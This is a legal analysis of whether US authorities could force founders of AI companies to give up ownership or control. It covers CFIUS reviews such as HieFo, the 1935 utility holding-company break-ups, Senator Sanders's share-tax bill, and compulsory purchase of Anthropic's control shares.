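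All eleven presidential orders have relied on a foreign person's involvement. Nine concerned Chinese buyers or owners. The other two stopped Nippon Steel, which is Japanese, and Broadcom, a chip company whose legal home was Singapore when it bid for Qualcomm. Broadcom's chief executive was an American citizen, and the company was already moving its legal home to the United States when President Trump blocked the bid in March 2018. It finished the move in April and later that year bought CA Technologies, an American software company, for almost $19 billion. CFIUS had no jurisdiction over that purchase because both companies were now American, although Broadcom's managers and shareholders were much the same as before.

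The power also applies only to transactions. When the President acted against the chip company HieFo, the Treasury Department's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* described CFIUS's work as dealing exclusively with risks "arising from a covered transaction". CFIUS has no general authority to decide who is fit to own a company. A founder who builds a company from nothing has not taken over an existing business, so there is no deal to review or undo. Section 721 therefore does not reach an American founder of this kind, both because the founder is not foreign and because there is no covered transaction.

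These limits apply only to Section 721, which provides that nothing in it affects any other authority of the President or Congress. An American founder can cite Section 721 to show that CFIUS cannot force a sale, but not that the rest of the government cannot.

### Ralls and HieFo

Ralls was a Delaware company owned by two Chinese nationals, both executives of the Chinese machinery maker Sany. In March 2012 it bought four small companies that held the rights to build wind farms in Oregon, where it planned to install Sany's turbines. The companies had land rights, permits, and contracts to connect to the grid and sell power. Their sites were in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training flights and bombing practice.

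Ralls notified CFIUS in June, after the purchase had closed. The committee told it to stop building, and on September 28, 2012, President Obama ordered it to give up the projects within 90 days. Ralls also had to clear the sites, including the concrete foundations. It later won a ruling on fair procedure. Although Ralls was incorporated in Delaware, the President could still act against it because CFIUS judged the company by the nationality of the people who controlled it.

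HieFo looked more American than Ralls. In April 2024, Emcore, a New Jersey maker of navigation equipment for aerospace and defense, sold a discontinued chip business to HieFo, a new Delaware company. HieFo paid $2.92 million and took on some liabilities, according to EMCORE (2024). The deal was a management buyout led by Genzao Zhang, who had been Emcore's vice-president of engineering. His co-founder, Harry Moore, had been a senior sales director there, GDN Online reported. HieFo hired nearly all the key scientists, engineers and operators and kept making the same chips at Emcore's site in Alhambra, California.

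The chips use indium phosphide, a semiconductor suited to lasers that send data through optical fiber. AI data centers need many of these chips. The Treasury Department identified the risks that someone could get access to Emcore's intellectual property and expertise, and that HieFo could divert chips away from the United States. Many of HieFo's staff had worked with this technology for years, so they probably learned little from the purchase. But it gave HieFo's owners the power to decide who else saw the technology and who received the chips.

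HieFo did not report the purchase until CFIUS staff had looked into it. According to Blank Rome, the law firm that advised HieFo on the sale, the committee asked for a notice shortly after the deal, and HieFo submitted it in late 2024 and early 2025. CFIUS then concluded that no mitigation would be adequate. Emcore, which had a new owner by then, blamed the buyer, writing in *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines* that HieFo had failed to resolve concerns about its own "ownership and control".

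On January 2, 2026, President Trump prohibited the purchase. His order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, describes HieFo as controlled by a Chinese citizen, without naming anyone. Debevoise describes the company as "co-founded and led by a Chinese citizen". HieFo had 180 days, until July 1, to give up everything it had bought, including contracts, equipment and patents, and could not keep copies of the intellectual property.

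The order distinguished people by nationality in two places. It exempted the American nationals on HieFo's board from the ban on HieFo's affiliates holding any interest in the assets. It also let CFIUS consider whether a proposed buyer was a US citizen or was owned by US citizens, and whether the buyer had financial, family or employment ties to HieFo. In the meantime, HieFo's staff could keep running the business but could not give outsiders access to it without CFIUS's approval.

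HieFo's sale took only 60 days. On March 3, Semtech (2026), a California chip company, announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash, after CFIUS raised no objection. That was almost twelve times what HieFo had paid for the business less than two years earlier, though HieFo had since restarted production and demand from data centers was growing fast. Semtech planned to expand the Alhambra site.

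Blank Rome describes the order as requiring the sale of all non-American shareholders' interests, but the order also required HieFo itself to give up the assets. Semtech then bought the whole company, so any American shareholders sold too. Their citizenship would have kept them from being treated as a threat, but they would still have lost their place in the company because its controlling owner was treated as one.

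HieFo is probably the closest that CFIUS has come to removing the founder of an American start-up. CFIUS could act because the start-up began by buying a business. Emcore had discontinued that business, but this makes little difference under the regulations. In one example in CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a company stops production a week before the sale, and a foreign buyer takes over its staff, know-how and customers. This still counts as acquiring a US business. Buying software alone does not, but buying it with the customer lists, brand and domain names can. The low price didn't protect the HieFo deal either, because the Treasury Department had refused to exempt small deals.

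### Citizens, permanent residents and dual nationals

Under CFIUS's rules, whether an individual counts as foreign depends on nationality, not residence. The rules define a foreign national as "any individual other than a U.S. national" (PocketLaw, *Foreign national*) and a US national as a citizen or someone who "owes permanent allegiance to the United States" (CustomsMobile, *U.S. national*). Neither definition mentions permanent residence.

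A lawful permanent resident, or green-card holder, is therefore a foreign national, however long they have lived in the United States. In immigration law, most courts have limited the phrase "permanent allegiance" to a small group who are American nationals by birth but not citizens, mainly people from American Samoa. That weakens the argument that a green-card holder who has settled for life owes permanent allegiance.

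The arms-export regulations define "foreign" differently. Under them, a lawful permanent resident is not a foreign person, as eCFR's *Foreign person* shows. An engineer with a green card can therefore work on a missile design without being treated as foreign, but would count as a foreign buyer when making an offer for the company that makes the missile. The difference makes some sense, since the export rules control access to information and the forced-sale rules control ownership, but it could easily surprise a founder who has passed every export check.

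An American citizen is a US national, and the definition has no exception for people who also hold another passport. It also includes naturalized citizens, so a founder who was born in China and became an American citizen before making a purchase is not a foreign person. CFIUS approved the sale of Grindr to a group led by such a buyer, James Lu.

A second nationality can matter to someone who is not American. Certain investors from a few close allies are exempt from CFIUS reviews of minority investments. The first three countries on the list were Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. A Canadian who is also a citizen of a country not on the list does not qualify. The exemption never covers control, so CFIUS can still review a Canadian who takes over an American company.

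A company owned by an American citizen can still count as foreign, because CFIUS's definition of control includes informal arrangements to act together. If an American held all the shares in a company but had agreed to vote them as a foreign government wished, the company would be under foreign control and so would be a foreign person. Officials would need evidence of an actual arrangement. Relatives abroad, sympathy for a foreign government or a past job at a foreign company would not amount to one, though each might lead CFIUS to look more closely.

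Foreign shareholders do not make a company foreign unless they control it. In one of the examples reproduced by FindLaw, unrelated foreign investors hold 45 percent of a company organized abroad, none of them has control, and Americans hold the rest. The company is not a foreign person, but it would be if one of those foreign investors had control. This test is looser than the TikTok law's 20 percent threshold.

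### Founders who start from nothing

A foreigner who sets up a new business in the United States makes what lawyers call a greenfield investment. In the regulations' example, a foreign company finances and builds a plant, hires staff, buys supplies and technology, and forms a new subsidiary to run it. Because the company has not acquired a US business, CFIUS cannot review the investment as a takeover, whatever country the founder comes from. If Zhang and Moore had built a new plant instead of buying Emcore's, there would have been no acquisition for CFIUS to review.

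Land is a partial exception because CFIUS can review some property deals that don't include a business. A foreign founder who built a data center beside an air base could face a review of the site.

The exemption can end before a start-up has a product or a customer. In another example in the regulations, a start-up has incorporated, registered a domain name, hired people, written business plans and rented an office. A foreign investor who had no part in those steps and now gains control is acquiring a US business. Two foreign founders with equal stakes could therefore be treated differently if one was there from the beginning and the other took control six months later.

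A later change in voting rights can also allow a CFIUS review, even if nobody sells the company. Suppose a permanent resident starts a company with two American partners, and no founder can decide anything alone. Before a stock-market listing, the board gives the permanent resident shares that carry far more votes than their economic value would suggest, enough to control the company. An American business has now come under foreign control, and CFIUS could review the change. If the founder had held those votes from the start, there would be no change to review.

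In his *America First Investment Policy* memorandum of February 21, 2025, President Trump proposed narrowing the greenfield exemption by working with Congress to strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield investments. He also aimed to restrict foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI. A law strengthening CFIUS's authority in this way could let it review a laboratory that a Chinese company opened in California, or perhaps a start-up with a Chinese founder.

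Little has come of this part of the plan. The greenfield example was still in the regulations in February 2026. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) still described the committee's jurisdiction as covering foreign takeovers, certain minority investments and certain real estate. Dechert's *CFIUS in 2026* (2026) found continuity that month, "without significant new restrictions on foreign capital".

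The memorandum also promised faster treatment for investors from friendly countries, and the Treasury has moved further on that promise. In February 2026 it announced progress on a program for investors it already knows. *CFIUS Initiative May Smooth Way For Some Foreign Investors* (Tuesley, Skerry and Kalinin, 2026) suggests that the program could help some of them. If Congress ended the greenfield exemption completely, Section 721 would no longer require the purchase of an existing business, but it would still require a foreign person, so it would not reach an American who founded a company without foreign partners.

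### Foreign money behind an American founder

Almost every large AI company needs outside capital, and much of the available capital is foreign. This gives CFIUS a possible way to reach a company whose founder is American, and officials have reportedly considered using it.

In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that Biden administration officials were discussing national-security reviews of some of Elon Musk's ventures, including SpaceX's satellite internet network, Starlink, and his purchase of Twitter. Musk was born in South Africa and is an American citizen. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials were uneasy about his threat to stop funding Starlink's service in Ukraine, his public comments on the war, which they thought favorable to Russia, and the foreign investors in the Twitter deal. The White House denied that such a review was under way. In November, President Biden said that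 Musk's relationships with other countries were "worthy of being looked at", but no public order followed.

Only the third worry gave CFIUS a possible case. Musk's conduct over Ukraine may have troubled officials most, but he was not a foreign person and had founded SpaceX himself. The Twitter deal had foreign backers. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia kept Twitter shares worth about $1.9 billion, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance put in $500 million, and a Qatari state fund put in $375 million. Together they supplied a little over 6 percent of the $44 billion price. If CFIUS had found that one of them gained a board seat or a say over users' data, it could have demanded an end to those rights or the sale of that investor's stake. Musk would have had to find other money, but he would still have owned Twitter.

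The Gulf states have since become important investors in AI. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor in the TikTok joint venture, has also invested in OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic. CFIUS can review a minority stake only if it gives the investor inside information or influence at a company in a sensitive field.

According to the Treasury Department, a right to technical information is enough to bring a foreign investment under review, even if the investor never uses that right. An investor can stay outside the rules by putting money into a fund that an American manager controls, provided that the investor gets no technical information and no say over the fund's decisions. Foreign governments that want only a financial return can therefore avoid review fairly easily, and so can the founders who take their money.

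When an investor does want more, the usual result is a delay and a change in the deal's terms, as happened with the chip designer Cerebras. In 2024 the Californian company put off its stock-market listing while CFIUS examined an investment by G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Cerebras and G42 changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and CFIUS cleared the deal in March 2025. Andrew Feldman, a co-founder of Cerebras, remained chief executive.

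The investor bears the loss because the President acts against a transaction, and undoing a transaction means putting the parties back roughly where they were before it. A founder's shares usually date from before the foreign investor arrived, so canceling the investment does not affect those shares. Zhang and Moore were in a different position because their own company was the foreign buyer.

Section 721 lets the President take "such action" as the President considers appropriate "to suspend or prohibit" a covered transaction. A President who wanted to go further could cite the breadth of "such action", but making an American founder sell shares that were never part of the deal would not suspend or prohibit the transaction. A founder facing such an order would have a strong argument that it exceeded the statute, although the limits on judicial review could make that argument harder to bring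 before a court.

A review can still restrict a founder who keeps every share. The American company counts as a party to the deal, so a mitigation agreement can bind it as well as the investor. The company might have to accept a security officer, limit who can see its code, or give the government consent rights like those in the U.S. Steel agreement. The founder can usually avoid these terms by giving up the investor, but that may be a poor choice for a company that needs billions of dollars for computing. A founder who cannot replace the money might have to sell. The pressure to sell would then come from the loss of capital, and the founder could choose the buyer.

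### Three founders

If an American citizen starts an AI company in San Francisco, raises money only from Americans and keeps a majority of the votes, CFIUS has no jurisdiction, even if she was born in Iran and still holds an Iranian passport. She is a US national, her company is not a foreign person, and founding it was not a takeover. CFIUS would still have no jurisdiction if she bought three competitors, although antitrust officials might review the purchases. The government would need a different law to act against her if it thought she was being reckless with a dangerous model.

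A second founder is a Canadian with a green card who started his company from scratch and holds its control shares. CFIUS could not have reviewed the founding. But the company is a foreign person because he controls it, despite its Delaware charter and American staff. When it buys a smaller American rival, the purchase is a covered transaction whatever the price, and the exemption for Canadian investors does not apply because the purchase gives him control of the rival. CFIUS would probably clear the purchase, since it clears most deals and is unlikely to see a Canadian founder as much of a threat. If it did not, the President could make the company give up the rival. The founder could have avoided the problem by becoming an American citizen before the purchase.

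The founder's original company should be safe, but merging it with the one he bought could put that in doubt. ByteDance had this problem after it bought Musical.ly. It objected that the 2020 divestiture order covered a business built largely on technology ByteDance had developed itself, and no court ever decided the point. A founder who adds a rival's engineers to his team and its code to his model could face the same dispute over how much of the combined business came from the purchase.

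The third founder is an American citizen whose largest backer is a Gulf sovereign wealth fund. The fund owns 18 percent of her company, has a board seat and sees technical reports on unreleased models. If the company works with controlled technology or sensitive data, CFIUS can review the investment. It could ask the fund to give up its board seat and its access to the reports. If that did not remove the risk, the President could order the fund to sell its stake, which would leave the founder with her shares and her job.

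But if the fund can also veto the company's budget or the sale of its main assets, the founder's company would be a foreign person, and CFIUS could review its purchases of other American businesses. Two parties can control a company at once. In the regulations' example of a joint venture split equally between an American and a foreign company, vetoes over important matters give both control. A promise not to use the votes would not help, because in another example a foreign buyer of half the shares has control even though it agrees not to vote them for ten years. The founder could end her company's foreign status by buying out the fund or persuading it to give up the vetoes.

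## The view that Congress could make American owners give up their shares

CFIUS cannot reach an American who founds an AI company without foreign partners, because Congress wrote Section 721 for foreign persons. On the broad view of forced divestiture, Congress could pass another statute that covers Americans. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, levy taxes, and take private property for public use if it pays the owner. None of these powers depends on the owner's nationality, so Congress could limit who may own an AI company, make the company pay a tax in shares, or buy a founder's shares even if the founder doesn't want to sell.

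### The break-up of the electricity holding companies

Congress has made American owners give up companies on a large scale before. In the early 1930s, most of the country's electricity came from utilities that belonged to holding companies, which exist mainly to own shares in other companies. Sixteen holding-company groups generated about 76 percent of the power from privately owned plants between 1929 and 1932, according to a 1995 staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

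The people at the top of these groups controlled far more than they had paid for. A top company raised most of its money by selling bonds and nonvoting preferred stock to the public. It then bought the voting shares of companies one level down, which had raised money in the same way, and so on down to the power plants. In 1931, the controlling shareholders of five groups held stock worth less than 1 percent of the group's assets. Holding companies charged their own utilities inflated fees, which the utilities passed on to customers, and no single state could regulate a group that operated in many. Their debts also made holding companies fragile, and 53 of them went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936.

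The Federal Trade Commission spent seven years investigating the utility industry and filled 101 volumes. Congress then passed the *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*. Section 11 of the Act required each holding company to shrink to a single connected utility system, plus closely related businesses. A company could keep a second system only if it was nearby, fairly small and unable to run economically on its own. Section 11 also required the SEC to eliminate needlessly complicated structures and unfair distributions of voting power among shareholders.

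Holding companies called this the "death sentence", and the House dropped it from the bill under pressure from the industry. According to a draft paper by Pérez-González (2014), *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance*, it became law only after a scandal over the companies' use of their utilities' money to lobby against it. In the paper's data, the share of electric utilities that belonged to a holding company fell from 86 percent in 1935 to about 41 percent in 1955. The share with more than two layers of corporate owners above them fell from 64 percent to about 2 percent. The utilities that became independent were more productive and more profitable than those that stayed in a group.

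Compliance with the Public Utility Holding Company Act was slow, though. The holding companies fought the law in court, and the SEC did not open proceedings against the largest of them until 1940. Compliance was almost complete only in 1952, seventeen years after the Act passed, whereas the TikTok law gave ByteDance 270 days.

### North American Co. v. SEC

The North American Company, based in New York, controlled about 80 companies with a combined capital value of more than $2.3 billion. They operated in seventeen states and the District of Columbia, supplied electricity to more than three million customers, and included a coal mine, railroads and amusement parks. The SEC ordered North American to keep its system around St. Louis and give up nearly everything else. North American argued that owning shares is not commerce, so Congress could not regulate it, and that the order took its property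 without compensation.

In *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. No justice dissented, though three took no part.

The Court was willing to assume that owning shares is not in itself commerce, but North American used its shares to control businesses in many states, which kept money, instructions and equipment moving across state lines. Congress can set conditions for anyone who uses interstate commerce, and if the harm comes from the pattern of ownership, it can change the ownership. The Court pointed out that it had settled much the same question in 1904, when it let the government break up a railroad holding company under antitrust law.

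On compensation, the Court said that Congress had weighed the benefits of common ownership against the damage to investors and customers, and that losing something valuable did not by itself make the law unconstitutional. It also said that shareholders stood to keep most of their money, because the Act did not require anyone to dump shares on the market for cash. A holding company could give a subsidiary's shares directly to its own shareholders, as North American had already done with its stock in Detroit Edison. The holding company had at least a year to comply, and the SEC could allow another. Both the SEC and a court had to check that any plan was fair.

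North American also wanted to prove that it had committed none of the abuses that had led to the Act. The Court considered this irrelevant because the law was "not designed to punish past offenders". Congress could remove a possible source of harm across an entire industry without proving wrongdoing by each company. An AI founder with a spotless record would find it just as hard to resist a general rule about ownership.

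A second 1946 case, *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC*, is even closer to an AI founder's situation. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the part of Section 11 on complicated structures and voting power, along with an SEC order dissolving two companies in the middle of a pyramid. The Court wrote that Congress "may compel changes in the voting rights and other privileges of stockholders". Congress had objected to control through a "disproportionately small investment", which fairly describes what control shares give a founder today.

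### How founders control AI companies

Control shares used to be unusual. In 2025, 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, including 15 of 31 technology companies, up from about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Legal scholars have long written about such shares, but the gap between voting power and financial stake at some AI companies is new. The structures described below come from Lichtenberg and from Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*.

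| Company | Source of control | Economic stake attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes | About 13% of the stock |
| Alphabet | Class B shares, held by founders and other leaders, carry ten votes each | The same per share as other classes |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit appoints the whole board | 26% of the stock |
| Anthropic | One Class T share elects most of the board, and one Class F share has 50.1% of other votes | None |

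Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, calls the arrangement "novel". The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees, including former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, have no financial interest in the company. The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, a company owned jointly by the seven co-founders. The Founder LLC uses this share to decide most shareholder votes and to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Neither share gives its holder any claim to profits, and issuing new stock cannot reduce the Class F share's voting power.

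The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent. If they all do, they could hold a majority of the shareholder votes with about 2 percent of the stock, close to the proportions of a 1931 utility pyramid.

A modern version of Section 11 could change voting rights instead of forcing a sale. Congress could require one vote per share at any company that trains the most powerful models, or limit the votes that one person may cast. Zuckerberg could then lose control of Meta while keeping all his shares and their full value. Such a law would be easier to defend than an order to sell because the owner would keep most of the value, which also made the 1935 Act easier to defend.

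The parallel has weak points. Congress repealed the 1935 Act in 2005, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* explains, so officials would need a new statute. The old one applied to holding companies, and an individual founder at the top of a single company would not have been one. Utilities also had captive customers and a long record of documented abuse, and Congress has compiled no similar record about AI founders. The Supreme Court has since put some limits on the commerce power, but mainly for noncommercial activities such as carrying a gun near a school, and a company that sells AI services nationwide is plainly engaged in commerce.

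### A tax paid in shares

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would give the government half of every large AI company. The bill calls AI a public resource because developers built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, and it concludes that the public should share in the wealth.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, regardless of the owner's nationality. AI receipts include those from data centers, the hardware inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, says the tax would cover companies from AI developers to semiconductor manufacturers. It would still cover a company that moved abroad if the company remained under American management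 or kept mostly the same shareholders, according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

The company would pay by issuing new stock until the Treasury held exactly half of every class, including any class with extra votes. Nobody would have to hand over existing shares, and the company's charter could not prevent it from issuing new ones.

Because each class would double in size, everyone's percentage would halve. For a founder with Zuckerberg's proportions, the arithmetic is:

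| Holder | Equity before | Votes before | Equity after | Votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 13% | 61% | 6.5% | 30.5% |
| Other private shareholders | 87% | 39% | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| Government | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Before the tax, the founder could win any ordinary shareholder vote alone. Afterwards, the founder and all the other private shareholders together could only tie with the government, so the government could block any proposal it disliked. To pass its own proposals, it would need the support of just one other shareholder, however small.

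Anthropic would be a stranger case because its Class F and Class T each consist of a single share, so giving the government half of each class would mean issuing it one more share in each. The founders would hold one Class F share and the government the other, and they would split the class's 50.1 percent of the votes. The trust and the government would each hold a Class T share, so neither could elect a majority of the board without the other. The bill's rules on issuing shares provide no way to break a tie between them.

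A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares. The President would appoint its seven members for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, from lists submitted by Senate and House leaders. No more than four could belong to one party, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would put as many representatives on each board as its votes allowed. These representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial soundness, and could put those goals ahead of profit without risking a shareholder lawsuit.

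Companies that mix AI with other business would have to split within 90 days. Afterwards the AI company could not run or finance any other kind of business, belong to a company that did, or share a director or officer with one. This rule could affect some founders more than the tax, which only dilutes owners. It would make American companies give up businesses they own, in about a quarter of the minimum time that the utilities had. Meta would have to part with its AI business, and Zuckerberg could not stay on as an officer or director of both halves. Amazon and Google would also have to give up their non-voting shares in Anthropic if a minority stake counts as holding the company.

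### Objections to the bill

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described the bill in June as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. President Trump has also talked about the public owning part of AI companies, but through stakes that the companies agree to give.

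Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who share the senator's aims. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (the first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator), argue that a government that owns half of an industry will want its share price to rise, and may therefore regulate it less strictly. They cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and say that dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. They would rather tax the energy that data centers use and have public institutions build AI models that compete with private ones.

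They wrote ten days before the senator introduced the bill, and parts of its text seem designed to address this worry, such as the commission's duty to consider safety and workers. But the yearly payout would be 5 percent of the fund's market value, so a commission that slowed a company down would also shrink voters' checks, and it would be hard to resist the pressure to avoid that in an election year.

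The American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* makes the free-market version of the objection, that government directors would use companies for political ends and companies would use the directors to get rules that kept competitors out. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of public stakes in general overlook the "civic dividends". Senator Sanders replies more directly that the public currently has no say. He told reporters that people need "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

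Funding the payments to the public is a separate difficulty. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the first payments could exceed $1,000 a person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, which Sanders said would come from dividends because the fund would not sell its shares. Since the government would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in dividends to all shareholders, and Sanders acknowledged that many of them make no profit.

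The bill would also make raising money expensive. Whenever a company sold new shares to an investor or gave them to an employee, it would have to issue the same number to the government for free. An investor would get about half as much of the company for the same money. AI companies depend heavily on outside capital, so this might slow them more than any vote the commission cast, an effect some of the bill's supporters would welcome.

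### Whether the bill is a tax or a taking

The government owes compensation for a taking but not for a tax. If the courts treated the stock transfer as a taking, the government might owe close to the $7 trillion the shares are supposed to be worth, which would make the plan pointless.

One can reasonably argue that the bill's requirement to pay in new stock is a tax. Congress has wide power to tax businesses, and the bill applies to every company above a threshold and is written into the tax code as an excise. Congress could presumably impose a very heavy tax in cash. A company that pays in new stock keeps its buildings, patents and cash.

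But the bill requires a company to hand over half of its ownership, whatever that is worth, and does not let it pay in cash instead. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that it was a taking for a federal program to make raisin growers hand over part of their crop in some years to support prices, even though the government could lawfully have limited how many raisins they sold. Shareholders would argue that Congress can tax AI companies heavily but cannot simply collect half of the ownership.

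The government could answer that raisins exist before officials collect them, while unissued shares belong to nobody. That difference is real but may not be enough, because shareholders own a fraction of the company, and the bill would cut that fraction in half and give the other half to the Treasury. The voting rights are probably the weakest part of the government's case, because a tax normally raises revenue, which doesn't require board seats. A bill that let companies pay in cash or non-voting stock would look much more like a tax, but it would also leave founders in control, which the senator wants to prevent.

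### Compulsory purchase

Congress could avoid that argument by paying the owners for their shares. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property for "public use" if it gives "just compensation". Porcaro notes that this power covers corporate stock as well as land, patents and copyrights.

The "public use" requirement is very loose, and the public need not physically use the property. In the 1960s, 72 private landowners held 47 percent of the land in Hawaii, and many families owned houses on land that they could only lease. The state passed a law that let it buy the land against the owners' wishes and sell it to the tenants. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. The Court held that the purchase only had to be rationally related to a conceivable public purpose, such as breaking up concentrated ownership, even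 if the land went directly from one private person to another.

A law to buy control of an AI company for national security would easily meet this test. A law to buy a founder's control shares and distribute the votes among the other shareholders would probably meet it too, since that is close to what Hawaii did with land. A founder would have a much better chance disputing the price.

Porcaro's argument concerns how much the government would have to pay. In his example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could buy all of them for $200 million, or get control by buying 51 percent for $102 million. If only a few shares carried the votes, it could buy just those. Anthropic has two such shares, and neither carries any claim on the company's profits or assets. He thinks compensation for them would be more than zero but might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation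 at which Anthropic hoped to list, and even "downright affordable". He gives the same warning about other AI companies controlled by a small group.

He does not think this is likely to happen soon, and he says courts might be skeptical of something so new. He adds that a President who tried it alone would face the objection that only Congress can authorize it.

### Whether control of Anthropic would be cheap

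The rules on compensation favor Porcaro more than one might expect. The usual measure is fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts consider what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained, a principle the Supreme Court stated in *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. Boston* (1910). The government would gain control of one of the most valuable companies in the world, but the trust would lose a share that was never meant to make anyone money. Its trustees might care deeply about losing the share but be unable to show any financial loss.

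The Founder LLC has a better claim. Its share lets it decide who fills the rest of the board and whether most shareholder proposals pass, and a buyer would pay a great deal for that control. A court would have to estimate the price if the founders are free to sell the share. If they are not, the share has no market, and the government would argue that it is worth little. The founders would answer that the government cannot pay nothing for control merely because they promised not to sell it.

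Market prices for votes offer limited help in valuing control. Alphabet's non-voting Class C shares trade at only a slight discount to its ordinary voting shares, but the founders' Class B shares dominate the voting, so an ordinary shareholder's vote rarely changes anything. The discount therefore doesn't show what a controlling block of votes is worth. If a court valued control of a $1.4 trillion company at 5 percent of the company's value, the government would owe $70 billion. Congress would have to fund that payment, though it is far less than the price of the whole company.

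The terms of the Class F share create a more awkward problem for the government. Lichtenberg reports that the share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If the government took the share, five founders could leave the LLC, and 90 days later the government would own nothing and the ordinary shareholders would control those votes. Congress could override the charter, as Senator Sanders's bill would, but that would create a permanent voting right that the founders never had, at the expense of the ordinary shareholders who would otherwise have received the votes. Those shareholders could also ask for compensation.

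The Class T share elects most of the board and has no expiration date, so a government that mainly wanted to run Anthropic might prefer to take that share. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Directors chosen by the government would have the same duty, and could not openly run the company as an arm of the Defense Department unless Congress changed that duty too.

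Ordinary shareholders would lose the most, about $280 billion if the takeover cut the share price by a fifth. Porcaro thinks their claim would be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic's filing warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. He is right that they cannot complain about losing control, since they never had it. But accepting the risk of independent trustees with a known purpose does not mean they accepted the risk of government control. Their case would depend on whether the loss of value counts as a taking even though they still own the shares, which is a hard test to meet.

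The founders' ordinary shares would lose value too. When the government takes part of someone's land, it normally has to pay for any loss in value to the part the owner keeps. The founders might argue for the same treatment, though the government would point out that the LLC owned the Class F share, while the founders owned their ordinary shares personally.

Buying the two shares could be cheap compared with buying Anthropic outright, but the price is much less certain than calling them worthless would suggest. The discount also depends on Anthropic's unusual structure. Zuckerberg's votes come with about 13 percent of Meta's stock, so the government would have to pay market value for that stock as well as paying for control. High-vote shares also commonly convert to ordinary ones when a founder transfers them, in which case the government would pay for the shares without getting the extra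 votes unless Congress overrode that rule. If Congress wanted only to end a founder's control, without taking it over, it could pass a one-vote-per-share law modeled on the 1935 law and not have to buy the founder's stock.

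## The view that the President could already take control of an AI company

A one-vote-per-share law, a tax paid in stock and a compulsory purchase would all need an act of Congress. On the view that existing powers are enough, a President who thought an AI company's leaders were endangering the country would not need to wait for one, because a President can control a company without owning any of it. Federal law already lets the President put defense orders ahead of a company's other work, make it accept a contract, take possession of a plant that refuses a military order, freeze foreign property, bar a supplier from defense systems and restrict exports.

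Used together, these powers could let the President decide who may use a company's AI models and on what terms. Companies usually have to obey first and sue afterwards. Judges defer heavily to officials on national security, and a lawsuit can last longer than a company can survive without customers or investors. A founder might therefore have little control over the business even while keeping every share.

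The argument is strong on control but weak on ownership, because these powers affect what a company does or whom it can sell to, and none lets a President transfer an American founder's shares to somebody else.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on emergency seizures comes from the Korean War. In April 1952, a few hours before a national steel strike, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as operating managers for the United States.

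Even this order did not change who owned the companies. According to the text on FindLaw, the managements would keep collecting and spending money in their companies' names, and shareholders could still receive dividends. The companies lost the right to run the mills as they chose, including the right to settle the pay and conditions that had caused the dispute.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. It had called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had also rejected emergency seizures as a way to stop strikes. Black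 held that the Constitution does not allow the President, as commander in chief, to take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production.

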